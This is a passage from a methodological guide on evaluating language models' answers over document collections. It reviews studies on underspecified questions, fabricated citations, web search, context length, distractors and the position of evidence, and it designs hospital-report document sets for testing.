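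The wording of the answers gave users little warning. Models hedged, with phrases such as "I think" or "might", in 27.3% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Given one right and one wrong answer picked at random, assuming the more hedged one was wrong would be correct about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Only 5.7% of attempted answers to incomplete questions stated whom or what the model had assumed the question was about, or noted that something was missing.

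These models asked for clarification much more often than the research agents did, probably because "this chief" refers to something plainly absent, while "a fungus" leaves a question that reads normally. Results from more natural questions fit this explanation. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) put 1,000 questions, more than half of them ambiguous, to ten older models. Even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. When asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones, but they also called many clear questions ambiguous.

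When Su and Cardie gave the models Wikipedia passages, average accuracy on the ambiguous questions rose from 46% to 55%, but the models asked for clarification even less often. A passage that answers one reading of a question may make the question seem unambiguous. A model that asks for clarification in a chat without documents may therefore not do so when given a collection of them.

Models usually, but not always, write better reports when they can ask the user clarifying questions. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *IDRBench*, shortened 100 research questions and had seven models write reports with and without the chance to ask. Another model played the user and answered their questions using a target report. The chance to ask brought the reports 6.4 points closer to the target on average (95% interval 5.1 to 7.8). Reports improved in 74% of cases and got worse in 20%.

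Some commercial research products ask questions before they start. *IntentRL* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the questions built into OpenAI's and Qwen's products uncovered only about a tenth of what the simplified requests had left out. Overall report scores rose from 36.6 to 40.3 for OpenAI and from 39.4 to 40.7 for Qwen.

Before the test starts, the tester should decide how to respond when the model asks for the missing information. The tester can record the request and stop, which measures how often the model detects that something is missing. Alternatively, the tester can reply with exactly the deleted information and score the second answer separately, which measures how well the model answers once the question is complete. The test needs the complete versions as a control here too, because a model that asks for more information on every question would otherwise seem good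 at detecting incomplete ones. *AgentAbstain* (2026) similarly pairs each case in which an agent should abstain with one in which it should act.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

In *What Makes a Good Query?*, Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026) link unspecific questions to more hallucination, which seems to contradict Wen and colleagues. They had the August 2024 version of GPT-4o answer six paraphrases of each of 369,837 questions from 13 standard collections. They counted a question as risky if at least four of the six answers were wrong. The same model labelled the questions for features such as negation, nested clauses and lack of specificity.

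Of the features associated with more errors, lack of specificity had the strongest association. Unspecific questions had 2.4 times the odds of being in a worse risk category, which would raise a 20% chance of being risky to about 37%. After adjustment for the other features and the source of the question, unspecific questions were still about 20 percentage points more likely to be risky.

This study is observational, so nobody removed anything from a question. The unspecific questions may also have been harder in ways the adjustment missed, and all the answers came from one model that is now more than two years old. Risk also varied with the type of task: 8% of questions were risky when the model had a passage to take the answer from, compared with 44.5% of open-ended questions without one. These were largely different questions, so the gap doesn't measure the benefit of supplying documents,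 but it is a reason not to apply the overall rates to tasks that supply them.

The studies seem to conflict mainly because they count different things. For example, they may differ in how they count the accurate, well-cited answer about St Anne's Hospital given to a user who wanted to know about Northfield.

| Measure | Result for the St Anne's answer |
|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues: score against the complete question | Low |
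| Wen and colleagues: citation precision | Perfect |
| Sadi and colleagues: agreement with the answer key | Wrong |
| Huang and colleagues: match with the reference answer | Wrong |
| Watson and colleagues: wrong answers to at least four of six paraphrases | Risky, if the model keeps choosing St Anne's |

Watson and colleagues call any wrong answer a hallucination, while Wen and colleagues use the word only for claims that the cited documents do not support. A model that guesses the wrong hospital and describes it accurately therefore hallucinates by the first definition but not by the second. For the same reason, selective risk can rise, as Sadi and colleagues found, while citation precision stays stable, as Wen and colleagues found. A wrong guess about the subject usually makes the whole answer to a short factual question wrong, but a long report on a neighbouring subject can still cover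 some of what the user needed, and all its citations can be sound.

Testers should label separately whether each answer addresses the complete question and whether the documents support its claims. If an answer fails only the first check, the question needs to be improved. If it fails the second, it contains an invented claim or a misreading, and adding the missing details to the question may not fix that.

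## Testing narrow topics and requests for citations

Adding a missing detail to a question usually improves the answer, but making the question more specific in other ways can make the answer worse. The user may ask about a narrow topic that few of the model's training texts mention, such as the twelve-bed Little Marsh Clinic. The user may also ask for dates, page numbers and references, which the model often gives whether or not it has that information.

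The second problem is easy to see in references because anyone can check whether a cited work exists. For *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models without web search to supply it in full. In 55.4% of the 24,518 responses, the title matched no paper in four databases. For the five models first released in 2026, the share was 35.3%. Even when a model named a real paper and gave a working identifier for it, the author list was right only about half the time, although the journal and year were almost always right. In the wrong lists, the first author was typically correct and the model had invented the others.

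Models seldom volunteer references. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, found no formal citations in 3,030 responses to questions that did not ask for any, though his software applied stricter criteria to these responses and could have missed informal mentions of papers. Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, compared 36 documents written by four systems. Stricter citation requirements went with more invalid or inconsistent references, while unconstrained prompts more often led to unsupported claims. A tester who counts only invented references will therefore overlook the unsupported claims and favour questions that don't ask for references.

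### Six literature reviews by GPT-4o

In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) varied how familiar the topic was and how broad the request was. In June 2025, they had GPT-4o write literature reviews on three mental disorders: depression, which is widely known and studied; binge eating disorder, which is less so; and body dysmorphic disorder, a preoccupation with perceived flaws in one's appearance, which is the least studied of the three. For each disorder, the model wrote a general overview and a specialised review of digital treatments. The researchers asked for about 2,000 words and at least 20 references in each review.

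The researchers searched several databases for each reference and, if they found nothing, checked the journal issue itself. Of the 176 references, 35 (19.9%) did not exist.

| Disorder | Fabricated, general review | Fabricated, specialised review | Fabricated, both reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depressive disorder | 1 of 35 (3%) | 3 of 33 (9%) | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| Binge eating disorder | 6 of 36 (17%) | 11 of 24 (46%) | 17 of 60 (28%) |
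| Body dysmorphic disorder | 10 of 31 (32%) | 4 of 17 (24%) | 14 of 48 (29%) |
| All three | 17 of 102 (17%) | 18 of 74 (24%) | 35 of 176 (20%) |

The model fabricated far fewer references on depression than on binge eating disorder or body dysmorphic disorder. Specialised reviews had a significantly higher fabrication rate than general reviews only for binge eating disorder (p = 0.01). For body dysmorphic disorder, the specialised review had the lower rate, and across all three disorders the difference was not significant (p = 0.21). Of the 141 real references, 64 contained an error, most often in the DOI, the permanent identifier of a published article.

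The specialised reviews on binge eating and body dysmorphic disorder each contained 13 real references. The model wrote 24 references for the first and only 17 for the second, fewer than the prompt required. There may have been little to cite, since Linardon and colleagues put the number of trials of digital treatments at over 100 for depression, about a dozen for binge eating disorder, and fewer still for body dysmorphic disorder. If a model can recall *R* real references on a subject and writes *K*, inventing the rest, the fabricated share is 1 − *R*/*K*. With *R* = 13, the share is 46% for the binge eating review and 24% for the body dysmorphic disorder review. The two rates may therefore differ only because the model stopped sooner in the second review.

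One review per condition is also too few to separate the effect of the prompt from random variation between runs. The significance tests treat the 24 references in a review as independent, but one poorly covered subtopic may lead to several invented references in a row. If references in the same review had a correlation of 0.1, the p-value for binge eating disorder would rise from about 1% to about 21%. A single review per condition is not enough to estimate this correlation, and the differences between disorders are uncertain for the same reason.

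When a model is tested only once per topic, its results can vary widely between topics. In *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, Seifi and Seyfi (2026) asked three models for exactly ten references on each of ten topics in neurocritical care, with search switched off. They instructed the models not to invent references, but 85 of the 300 (28.3%) did not exist. Grok-4 invented none of its ten references on raised pressure in the skull but nine of its ten on brain monitoring. GPT-5.3 invented seven on the first topic and six on the second. Grok-4 may be more reliable on the first topic, or its result there may have been due to chance.

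Seifi and Seyfi allowed for this clustering when they compared models. Grok-4 fabricated 50% of its references and GPT-5.3 fabricated 27%, a difference with a p-value of about 0.07. A test that treated the 200 references as independent would have given a p-value below 0.001.

### Recent papers and obscure fields

Asking for recent work sharply lowers the share of references that are real. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) put 144 questions from six academic areas to four older models without search. The basic version of the prompt asked for a paragraph with five references. A second version restricted the publication years, and a third asked for a survey of three or four approaches with eight references. Software then looked for each reference in two databases.

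| Model | References confirmed, basic | References confirmed, restricted years | References confirmed, survey | Confirmed per answer, basic | Confirmed per answer, survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 38.1% | 11.9% | 47.5% | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o | 23.5% | 1.9% | 20.3% | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8% | 1.1% | 3.8% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 9.0% | 1.4% | 2.0% | 0.4 | 0.1 |

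The software left between 36% and 61% of the references undecided, depending on the model and version. The researchers checked 35 of these by hand and found that 16 were fabricated, 4 were real, and the other 15 remained unclear.

At most 2.6% of the references in the date-restricted version fell outside the permitted years, so checking only the dates would have revealed few errors. But every permitted period ended in 2025, and half were five years or shorter, so the restriction changed which papers the models had to know as well as adding a rule. A tester can separate these two effects by including an older period, such as 2005 to 2010. If the model does well on that period, recent papers are the source of the difficulty.

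The survey version also changed both the breadth of the question and the number of references. The last two columns of the table help separate these effects. Llama's number of confirmed references per answer hardly changed, as expected if it added invented references to a fixed number of real ones. Claude Sonnet's doubled, so the broader question seems to have led it to cite more papers it knew. Qwen's fell by about two thirds, which adding invented references can't explain.

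In an audit of 69,557 citations by ten models without search, Naser compared requests for "recent and influential" references with requests for "seminal and foundational" ones. All ten models did worse on recent work. He reports fabrication rates of 74.1% for the first wording and 55.0% for the second. Both exceed the audit's overall rate of 41.7%, so they must cover only some of its citations, and the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

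The rate also varied by field. Naser found a rate of 26.6% for language processing and AI and 50.1% for structural engineering. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 40 fields of computer science. The share of invalid references ranged from 29% for computational linguistics to 80% for digital libraries. These patterns fit the idea that models invent more references in fields that appear less in their training data.

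Some of the variation may come from how references are checked, though. Obscure papers are harder to find in databases, so an automated check can count a real paper as invented. Naser classed a reference as hallucinated unless it closely matched a database record. Under a looser criterion, the overall hallucination rate fell from 41.7% to 17.4%, and the range across models fell from 11.4–56.8% to 9.3–23.8%. Another model searched the web for 75 of the near matches and classified 71 as real. Testers who supply their own documents can avoid this problem because they have a complete list of the documents the model could cite.

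### Whether more detailed instructions help

Telling a model to be careful with its references has a small effect at best. In *Accuracy and Error Patterns of References Generated by Large Language Models*, Adıgüzel and Çeler (2026) asked ChatGPT (GPT-5) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for references on ten topics in root-canal treatment. They used three prompts: a simple request, one requiring papers listed in the medical database PubMed, and one telling the model to act as an expert librarian and give only real references with correct DOIs. Each prompt asked for five references, for a total of 300.

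An invented reference scored 0, a real one with errors 1, and a fully correct one 2. ChatGPT's average rose from 1.22 with the simplest prompt to 1.28 with the strictest, and Claude's rose from 1.70 to 1.88. The effect of the prompt was not significant (p = 0.25), but with only ten topics the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. The difference between the models was much larger. The PubMed requirement may have done some harm, since 37% of the references under it had an error in the title, compared with 24% for the simple request and 17% for the librarian prompt.

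Each model in Adıgüzel and Çeler's test invented only one of its 150 references, compared with a rate of 28.3% in Seifi and Seyfi's test, where the prompt also forbade inventions. Search could explain part of the gap, because Adıgüzel and Çeler used the chatbots' ordinary web versions and did not report whether search was on. The models and topics also differed.

More detailed questions can greatly improve accuracy on reasoning tasks. Kim (2025), in *DETAIL Matters*, had GPT-4 generate 30 detailed tasks and rewrite each in two vaguer versions. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 60% on the vaguest version to 83% on the most detailed, and the accuracy of o3-mini, a smaller model, rose from 34% to 68%. The gain was largest for mathematical problems, from 45% to 92%. Accuracy changed little for decisions in open-ended scenarios, at 52%, 55% and 54% for the three levels of detail.

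A one-point fall across six scenarios is no evidence for Kim's suggestion that too much detail may constrain a model on open-ended tasks. The gains are also hard to interpret, because the vaguer versions were written under an instruction to remove guidance and constraints, and nobody checked the resulting versions by hand. Some of the vague mathematical problems may have lacked information needed to solve them. If so, the experiment largely shows the effect of missing information again.

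Schreiter's thesis further supports an upper limit on useful specificity. More specific nouns made little difference, but more specific verbs significantly lowered scores on reasoning tasks. His software chose the replacement words from a dictionary database, so some of the rewritten questions may have sounded unnatural. Each model did best in a middle range of specificity, perhaps partly because the wording there was more ordinary.

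Neither study tested references or supplied documents, and they don't establish one ideal level of detail. Adding details to the question, such as "between 2019 and 2023", helps only until the question is complete, but a tester can always demand more detail in the answer, such as page numbers. A test should add these two kinds of detail in separate versions of the question.

### References from models with search

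A model with web search can look up a reference instead of recalling it. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave three models with web search (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash) the title and first author of each of 931 real papers and asked for the full reference.

| Papers | Details correct, all models | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
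|---|---|---|---|---|
| Often cited, 2010–2022 | 92.7% | 91.7% | 93.4% | 93.1% |
| Rarely cited, 2015–2025 | 82.0% | 81.4% | 77.8% | 86.8% |
| Recent, 2025–2026 | 65.0% | 56.9% | 54.7% | 83.4% |

Rarity still mattered, though much less for Gemini. For recent papers, all three models searched more than 97% of the time, so the errors did not come from a failure to search. They may have occurred partly because search engines had not yet indexed the newest papers. GPT-5's accuracy on AI papers fell from 60% for papers from 2025 to 35% for papers from 2026, although both years came after its training data ended.

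Most of the errors were omissions. The models left out 10.1% of the details and invented 1.8%. This 1.8% is not comparable with the 35.3% that Topaz and colleagues found for 2026 models, because the models here described a paper that the user had already named, while theirs had to find a suitable one. The difference therefore can't be attributed to search.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked the web links in answers from models and research agents that could search the web. Across ten older systems, 3% to 13% of the links were dead and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a large web archive. Most of these pages probably never existed, though the archive misses some real ones. Google's research agent gave about 113 links per answer and had the highest rate, 13.3%, while OpenAI's gave 41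 and had a rate of 3.5%.

In the same study, three models answered questions from 32 fields. The share of dead links, including links to pages that had once existed, ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. When the researchers gave the models a tool for checking links, the share of confirmed dead links fell below 1% for all three.

Online search does not guarantee better references. Xu and colleagues tested 13 models with and without it and found no consistent effect, though they switched on step-by-step reasoning at the same time. A tool built around a medical library may do better. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* compared models' advice about an operation on children. All 47 references from the medical search tool OpenEvidence were verifiable, while DeepSeek invented 13 of its 39. A perfect result on 47 references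 is still compatible with a true fabrication rate of up to about 8%.

None of these studies covers a model released after May 2026 or tests search within a set of supplied documents, so the tester has to measure both.

### Crossing rarity with breadth

The hospital reports can supply a set of four questions in which rarity and breadth vary separately.

| | Familiar subject | Rare subject |
|---|---|---|
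| Narrow | How did the number of infections that patients caught at Northfield Hospital change between 2019 and 2023? | How did the number of infections that patients caught at Little Marsh Clinic change between 2019 and 2023? |
| Broad | How did the numbers of infections, falls and medication errors among patients at Northfield Hospital change between 2019 and 2023? | How did the numbers of infections, falls and medication errors among patients at Little Marsh Clinic change between 2019 and 2023? |

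Each question ends with the same request, such as "Cite four documents, with title, date and page number." The set should contain the same number of relevant documents on each hospital. Otherwise the rare subject will also have less evidence, and the tester can't tell whether rarity or lack of evidence changed the answers. To confirm that one subject is more familiar to the model, the tester can first ask all four questions without documents or search.

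The four cells show whether narrowing the question raises the error rate more for a rare subject than for a familiar one. For each subject, the tester subtracts the error rate for the broad question from the rate for the narrow one, then compares the two differences. In the Linardon data, asking for a more specialised review raised the fabrication rate by 6 percentage points for depression and 29 for binge eating disorder, the less familiar subject, a difference of 23 points. With body dysmorphic disorder as the rare subject instead, the rate fell by 9 points, so the difference was −15. A test therefore needs several familiar and several rare subjects.

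The number of references requested should stay fixed and be no larger than the number of relevant documents. A separate version of the test can ask for too many, such as eight when only four documents are relevant. The right response is to cite those four and say that there are no more. For every answer, the tester should record both how many references the model gave and how many of those exist, because 13 real references out of 17 is a different result from 13 out of 24.

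Refusals should be counted separately, because declining requests lowers the fabrication rate across all responses. In the test by Topaz and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest such rate, 10.2%, but it declined 52.1% of the requests. Among the requests it answered, its fabrication rate (a form of selective risk) was 21.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fabricated references in 13.0% of all responses but rarely declined, so the references it gave were more likely to exist.

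To measure the effect of asking for more detail, the tester can request only titles in one version and titles, dates and page numbers in another, and score each item separately. An invented reference can carry a working identifier. In the reviews by Linardon and colleagues, 21 of the 33 DOIs attached to invented references led to real but unrelated articles. The tester also needs a separate label for whether a real document supports the claim.

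Repeating a request also helps to identify which references to check first. In Naser's audit, 88.9% of the references that a model gave in at least two of three runs matched a real paper, compared with 28.6% of those it gave only once. Still, about one in nine of the repeated references had no match.

Finally, the tester should run every question with web search off and again with it on, keeping the documents and wording the same, and note whether the tool searched. In the test by Rao and Callison-Burch, GPT-5 skipped the search for 12% of the often-cited papers. With search on, an answer may cite a real web page that is not among the supplied documents. If the instructions were to use only those documents, the tester should label this as a broken instruction, not a fabrication.

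## Building document sets that separate number, length and content

To measure how the collection affects the answers, the tester asks the same complete question throughout and changes the number of documents, their total length and the competing material one at a time. The work is mostly choosing and merging files, with some planning.

A good first step is to nest the sets, so that each larger set contains every document in the smaller ones. The tester picks out the evidence documents, which contain the answer, and shuffles the rest. If two of 300 documents are evidence, the smallest set might hold those two and the first eight others, the next set might add 90 more, and the largest might hold all 300. Any change in the answers between 10 and 100 documents then comes from adding the 90, since the original ten are still there. An odd document among the first eight will be in every set, though,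 so the tester should repeat the procedure with several shuffles.

Nested document sets suit a question whose correct answer is the same in every set, such as how many infections occurred in two named years. To make a set smaller, the tester should remove whole documents known to be irrelevant. Some software shortens a long context by cutting out its middle, and *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) points out that this can delete the evidence.

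### More documents at the same length

In nested sets, the number of documents and the total length still grow together. *More Documents, Same Length* (Levy, Mazor and colleagues, 2025) held the length constant. Its questions require facts from several documents. In MuSiQue, one of its two collections, each question comes with 20 paragraphs from Wikipedia. Only 2 to 4 contain the necessary facts, and the rest are distractors on related topics. The researchers removed distractors until only the necessary documents remained, and made up the lost length by extending the remaining documents with more text from the same Wikipedia articles. They kept the relevant information in the same position.

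Most models did worse with more documents, by up to 20%, while Qwen2 did about equally well with any number. Results on MuSiQue show this decline for an older model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The scores, from 0 to 1, measure the overlap in words between an answer and the correct one.

| Tokens in the question and documents | 2–4 documents | 8 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
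|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2,000 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 2,000–2,500 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| 2,500–3,000 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Over 3,000 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

Each row compares the same questions at the same length. The questions differ between rows, so the lower scores further down may have causes other than length.

This design changes the documents' content as well as their number. With few documents, the extra text continues the articles that contain the evidence, but with 20 documents, much of it comes from other articles on similar topics. Levy and colleagues therefore also tried distractors drawn at random from Wikipedia. As the number of random documents rose, the larger models did better on MuSiQue but significantly worse on the second collection, 2WikiMultihopQA. A relevant document has about ten sentences in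 MuSiQue but only two in 2WikiMultihopQA, so the researchers suggest that models may depend more on background from related passages in the second collection.

Random documents can be harmless or even helpful, but a tester can't assume they will be. Splitting the same text into more files avoids this uncertainty.

### How competing text draws attention from the evidence

The way models process text suggests why resemblance could matter more than length. Before it produces a token, a model compares what it needs at that point with every earlier token in the context. Each comparison gives a score, *s*, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. A token's share determines how strongly it influences the result. This mechanism is called attention. If the evidence has score *s*∗ and the other tokens have scores *s*ⱼ, the share of the evidence is:

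*a*∗ = exp(*s*∗) / (exp(*s*∗) + sum of exp(*s*ⱼ))

The exponential function gives high scores far more weight than low ones. For simplicity, suppose the evidence and each rival statement each count as one token and score 10, while neutral tokens score 0.

| Text around the evidence | Share of the evidence |
|---|---|
| 1,000 neutral tokens | 0.96 |
| 1,000 neutral tokens and one rival | 0.49 |
| 1,000 neutral tokens and five rivals | 0.17 |
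| 23,000 neutral tokens | 0.49 |
| 111,000 neutral tokens | 0.17 |

One rival takes as much attention as about 22,000 neutral tokens. This weakening of the evidence is called attention dilution. Neutral text can also weaken the evidence if there is enough of it. With the 923,000 tokens of the TikTok collection, the evidence's share of attention would be 0.02 if those tokens all scored 0, and 0.78 if they all scored −5. The effect of length therefore depends on how low the model scores irrelevant text. A real model also computes many sets of shares in parallel, so no single share determines the answer.

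### Neutral text and rival statements

*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) compared neutral and competing text of equal length in five small open models (0.5 to 3 billion parameters). Each context contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended by asking for that code. The neutral text consisted of random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. The competing text consisted of statements in the same format. Most were about other things, but some were rivals that gave a different code for the river.

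Neutral text barely reduced accuracy. Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model that Liu tested most fully, gave the right code in 96% to 100% of cases with up to 32,000 tokens of it. With competing statements, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. In contexts of up to 2,048 tokens, where Liu could separate the rivals from the other statements, the rivals caused nearly all of the drop. Across the five models, accuracy in these shorter contexts was 97% to 100% without a rival and 25% to 52% with at least one. Every context of 4,096 tokens or more contained a rival, so the experiment doesn't show how the other statements affect accuracy at those lengths.

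Much of this loss was unavoidable. When two statements give different codes for the river and nothing shows which is correct, even a perfect reader can only guess. A random pick would be right 50% of the time with one rival statement and 25% with three. The contexts contained 0.8 rivals on average at 512 tokens and 3.2 at 2,048, so an accuracy of 25% to 52% is about what guessing would give. The experiment shows that contradictions lower accuracy much more than neutral text does in this task, but it doesn't show that the models handled the contradictions badly. A test with rival statements must either tell the model which source to believe or accept a report of the disagreement as correct.

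Liu also measured the share of attention that went to the evidence in 126,473 trials. Depending on the model, this share explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how far the probability of the right code fell, while length explained 2% to 8%. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the probability hardly changed until the share dropped to about 0.35, then fell steeply. This fits the dilution account, but Liu observed attention without altering it, so the relationship may not be causal. These measurements all come from one artificial lookup task.

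### Whether length alone does harm

Du, Tian and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025). They took short problems in arithmetic, school mathematics, general knowledge and programming, and inserted filler between the information and the question. To check that the models could still find the information, they separately asked them to repeat it word for word. With 30,000 tokens of filler, Llama 3.1 8B repeated 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems exactly, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%.

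Du and colleagues first used essays as filler, then blank space. Finally, they masked the filler, which kept its positions but stopped the model from attending to it. With 30,000 masked positions between the information and the question, the two small models in this test, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, still lost at least 7.9 percentage points on every task. Accuracy also fell by up to 20% when the information was next to the question and 30,000 tokens of blank space came before both.

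Liu disputes the masked test because masking leaves a long gap in the position numbering. A model does not encounter such gaps in training, so the gap itself might cause the errors. In the lookup task with 32,000 tokens of neutral text, Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 46 points when the text was masked but none when it was visible. The drop under masking therefore can't be used to measure the effect of length.

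Liu did reproduce the loss on general-knowledge questions, where two models dropped 11 to 18 points with 30,000 masked tokens. A smaller comparison, with 4,096 tokens and Qwen2.5-1.5B, suggests that the loss depends heavily on the kind of filler.

| Filler | Accuracy on general-knowledge questions |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1% |
| Neutral text, visible | 57.5% |
| Neutral text, masked | 53.9% |
| Blank space | 36.0% |

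Blank space did more harm than neutral text, possibly because long blank stretches are rare in training data. Ordinary documents are therefore better filler for a document set than blank pages.

Liu's objection does not apply to Du and colleagues' first experiment, since the essays were visible prose that gave no rival answers. With about 26,000 tokens of essays, Mistral's accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 70.6% to 35.5%. The tasks probably explain much of the disagreement, because finding a code only requires copying it, while a mathematics problem requires the model to combine several facts. Liu accepts that length may hurt reasoning. Adding the same text to the hospital reports may therefore affect answers to "How many infections were there in 2023?" and "By how much did infections fall?" differently, so a test should include both.

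The larger models that Du and colleagues tested, all now old, lost fewer points in most tests. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 7 points on mathematics and 1 on general knowledge, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 on mathematics. Claude's reported score on general knowledge fell by 68 points, but two of its four rows of results are identical, which suggests a copying error.

The instructions can also change the effect of length. When Du and colleagues had Mistral copy out the relevant information and then solve the problem from the copy alone, its accuracy with 26,000 tokens of essays rose to 66.7%. The same method improved GPT-4o's answers about documents by up to 4 points. A tester who asks for supporting quotations should therefore do so in every test cell.

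### Similar passages that give no rival answer

Most collections contain more lookalikes than contradictions. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) kept the context length fixed, at up to 128,000 tokens, and replaced a growing share of the filler with lookalikes, which were Wikipedia passages relevant to the question but without the answer. The first replacements reduced performance the most. On one set of questions, 58% of Qwen2.5-7B's total drop in performance had occurred by the time lookalikes made up 10% of the filler.

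The attention formula helps explain this. In Llama 3.1 8B, each distractor token counted for as much as about 340 tokens of repeated filler. If distractors make up a tenth of the text around the evidence, they receive about 97% of the attention given to that text, so adding more distractors can take little more from the filler.

Gao and colleagues also shortened contexts of about 131,000 tokens by removing either only distractors or only unrelated passages. As the contexts shrank to 47,000 tokens, the two methods improved the answers about equally. Removing distractors was better only once almost all of them were gone.

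Removing unrelated passages helped even though every distractor stayed in place. The formula predicts little gain from this if the distractors already hold most of the attention, so the improvement is evidence that length itself can hurt performance. Another possible explanation is that random Wikipedia passages compete for attention more strongly than the repeated filler did.

Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) used an easily copied design in *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*. They gave two small models one passage with the answer and 19 similar ones. In a second version, they replaced 15 of the 19 with less similar passages of the same length.

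| Passages supplied to Phi-2 | Exactly correct answers |
|---|---|
| The evidence alone | 52.5% |
| The evidence and 19 similar passages | 24.5% |
| The evidence, 4 similar and 15 less similar passages | 30.5% |

The replacement recovered 6 of the 28 points lost, with a 95% interval of 1 to 11. Length can't explain all of the remaining 22 points, because four similar passages were still present, and Gao and colleagues' results suggest that the first few do the most harm. For the other model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the gain was 4.5 points, with an interval that included zero, and the gain disappeared with longer passages.

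For a tester, the comparison between no distractors and a few is therefore more informative than one between many and very many.

### Where the evidence sits

A document's position in the context can also affect the answer. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues found that models answered well when the evidence was near the beginning or end of the context and poorly when it was in the middle. The models they tested are now several generations old.

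*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, placing the one document that contained the answer at five different positions among 20. In English, scores at the best and worst positions differed by 6.8 points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. Gaps of two or three points may be chance, since the best of five scores will exceed the worst even when position has no effect. If moving the document randomly changed whether a tenth of the answers were right, the typical gap with 500 questions would be about two points. DeepSeek-V4 had a larger gap in Arabic, 6.2 points.

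Other tests still find that recent models do worse with information in the middle of a text. In *General Decision Models*, Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) hid a relevant sentence in texts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model that only chooses among given options, all did worst when the sentence was near the middle. In *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026), three models given 32,000 tokens did best when the evidence was in the last tenth of the context.

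The effect of position seems to depend on the surrounding text. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed a mathematics problem either at the end of a context or in the middle. When the context contained 64,000 tokens of solved problems, MiMo-v2-Flash got 96% right at the end and 8% in the middle. When it contained unrelated prose instead, the model scored 2 percentage points higher in the middle than at the end. Across the first five models tested, 76% of the wrong answers to problems in the middle matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems.

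Four newer models did better when the surrounding problems were solved. At 64,000 tokens, three stayed within 4 points of their scores with the task at the end, but MiMo-V2.5-Pro lost 32. With unsolved problems, all four lost 16 to 56 points, depending on the model and length. These losses may overstate the risk for a user with a collection of documents. The researchers moved the whole task, so the model had to pick out one question among many, whereas a user normally asks a single question after the documents. Each result is also based on only 50 problems.

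The position of the evidence may affect any current model's answers, so it should be the same in every set. But as the context grows, a document that stays halfway through it moves farther from the question, and keeping that distance fixed changes the document's relative position. A practical solution is to run every set with the evidence at the beginning, in the middle and at the end, equally often, and to report the three results separately as well as their average.

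Many products arrange uploaded files in an order the user can't see. The tester can control the order by pasting the documents into the question, if they fit, or by merging them into one file, if the tool reads the whole file. The tester should mark the start of each document the same way in every set.

### Eight document sets for one question

Suppose a model is asked, "How did the number of infections that patients caught at Northfield Hospital change between 2019 and 2023?" The 2019 inspection report records 46 infections, the 2023 report records 29, and no other document gives either figure, so the correct answer is that the number fell by 17. All documents are 3,000 tokens long unless the table gives another length. The neutral documents are council minutes about roads and libraries.

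| Set | Documents | Tokens | What accompanies the two reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence only | 2 | 6,000 | Nothing |
| Neutral | 20 | 60,000 | 18 neutral documents |
| Long neutral | 20 | 600,000 | 18 neutral documents of 33,000 tokens each |
| Split neutral | 200 | 600,000 | The same text as in "Long neutral", cut into 198 documents |
| Few similar | 20 | 60,000 | 16 neutral documents and 2 infection reports from other hospitals |
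| All similar | 20 | 60,000 | 18 infection reports from other hospitals |
| Labelled draft | 20 | 60,000 | 17 neutral documents and a draft of the 2023 report that gives 38 infections and states that a later version replaces it |
| Unlabelled draft | 20 | 60,000 | The same, without the statement about a later version |

To keep the sets nested, each long neutral document should begin with one of the 18 short ones, and "All similar" should include the two infection reports from "Few similar". Most pairs of sets then differ in only one respect.

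| Comparison | What changes |
|---|---|
| "Neutral" and "Long neutral" | Total length |
| "Long neutral" and "Split neutral" | Number of documents |
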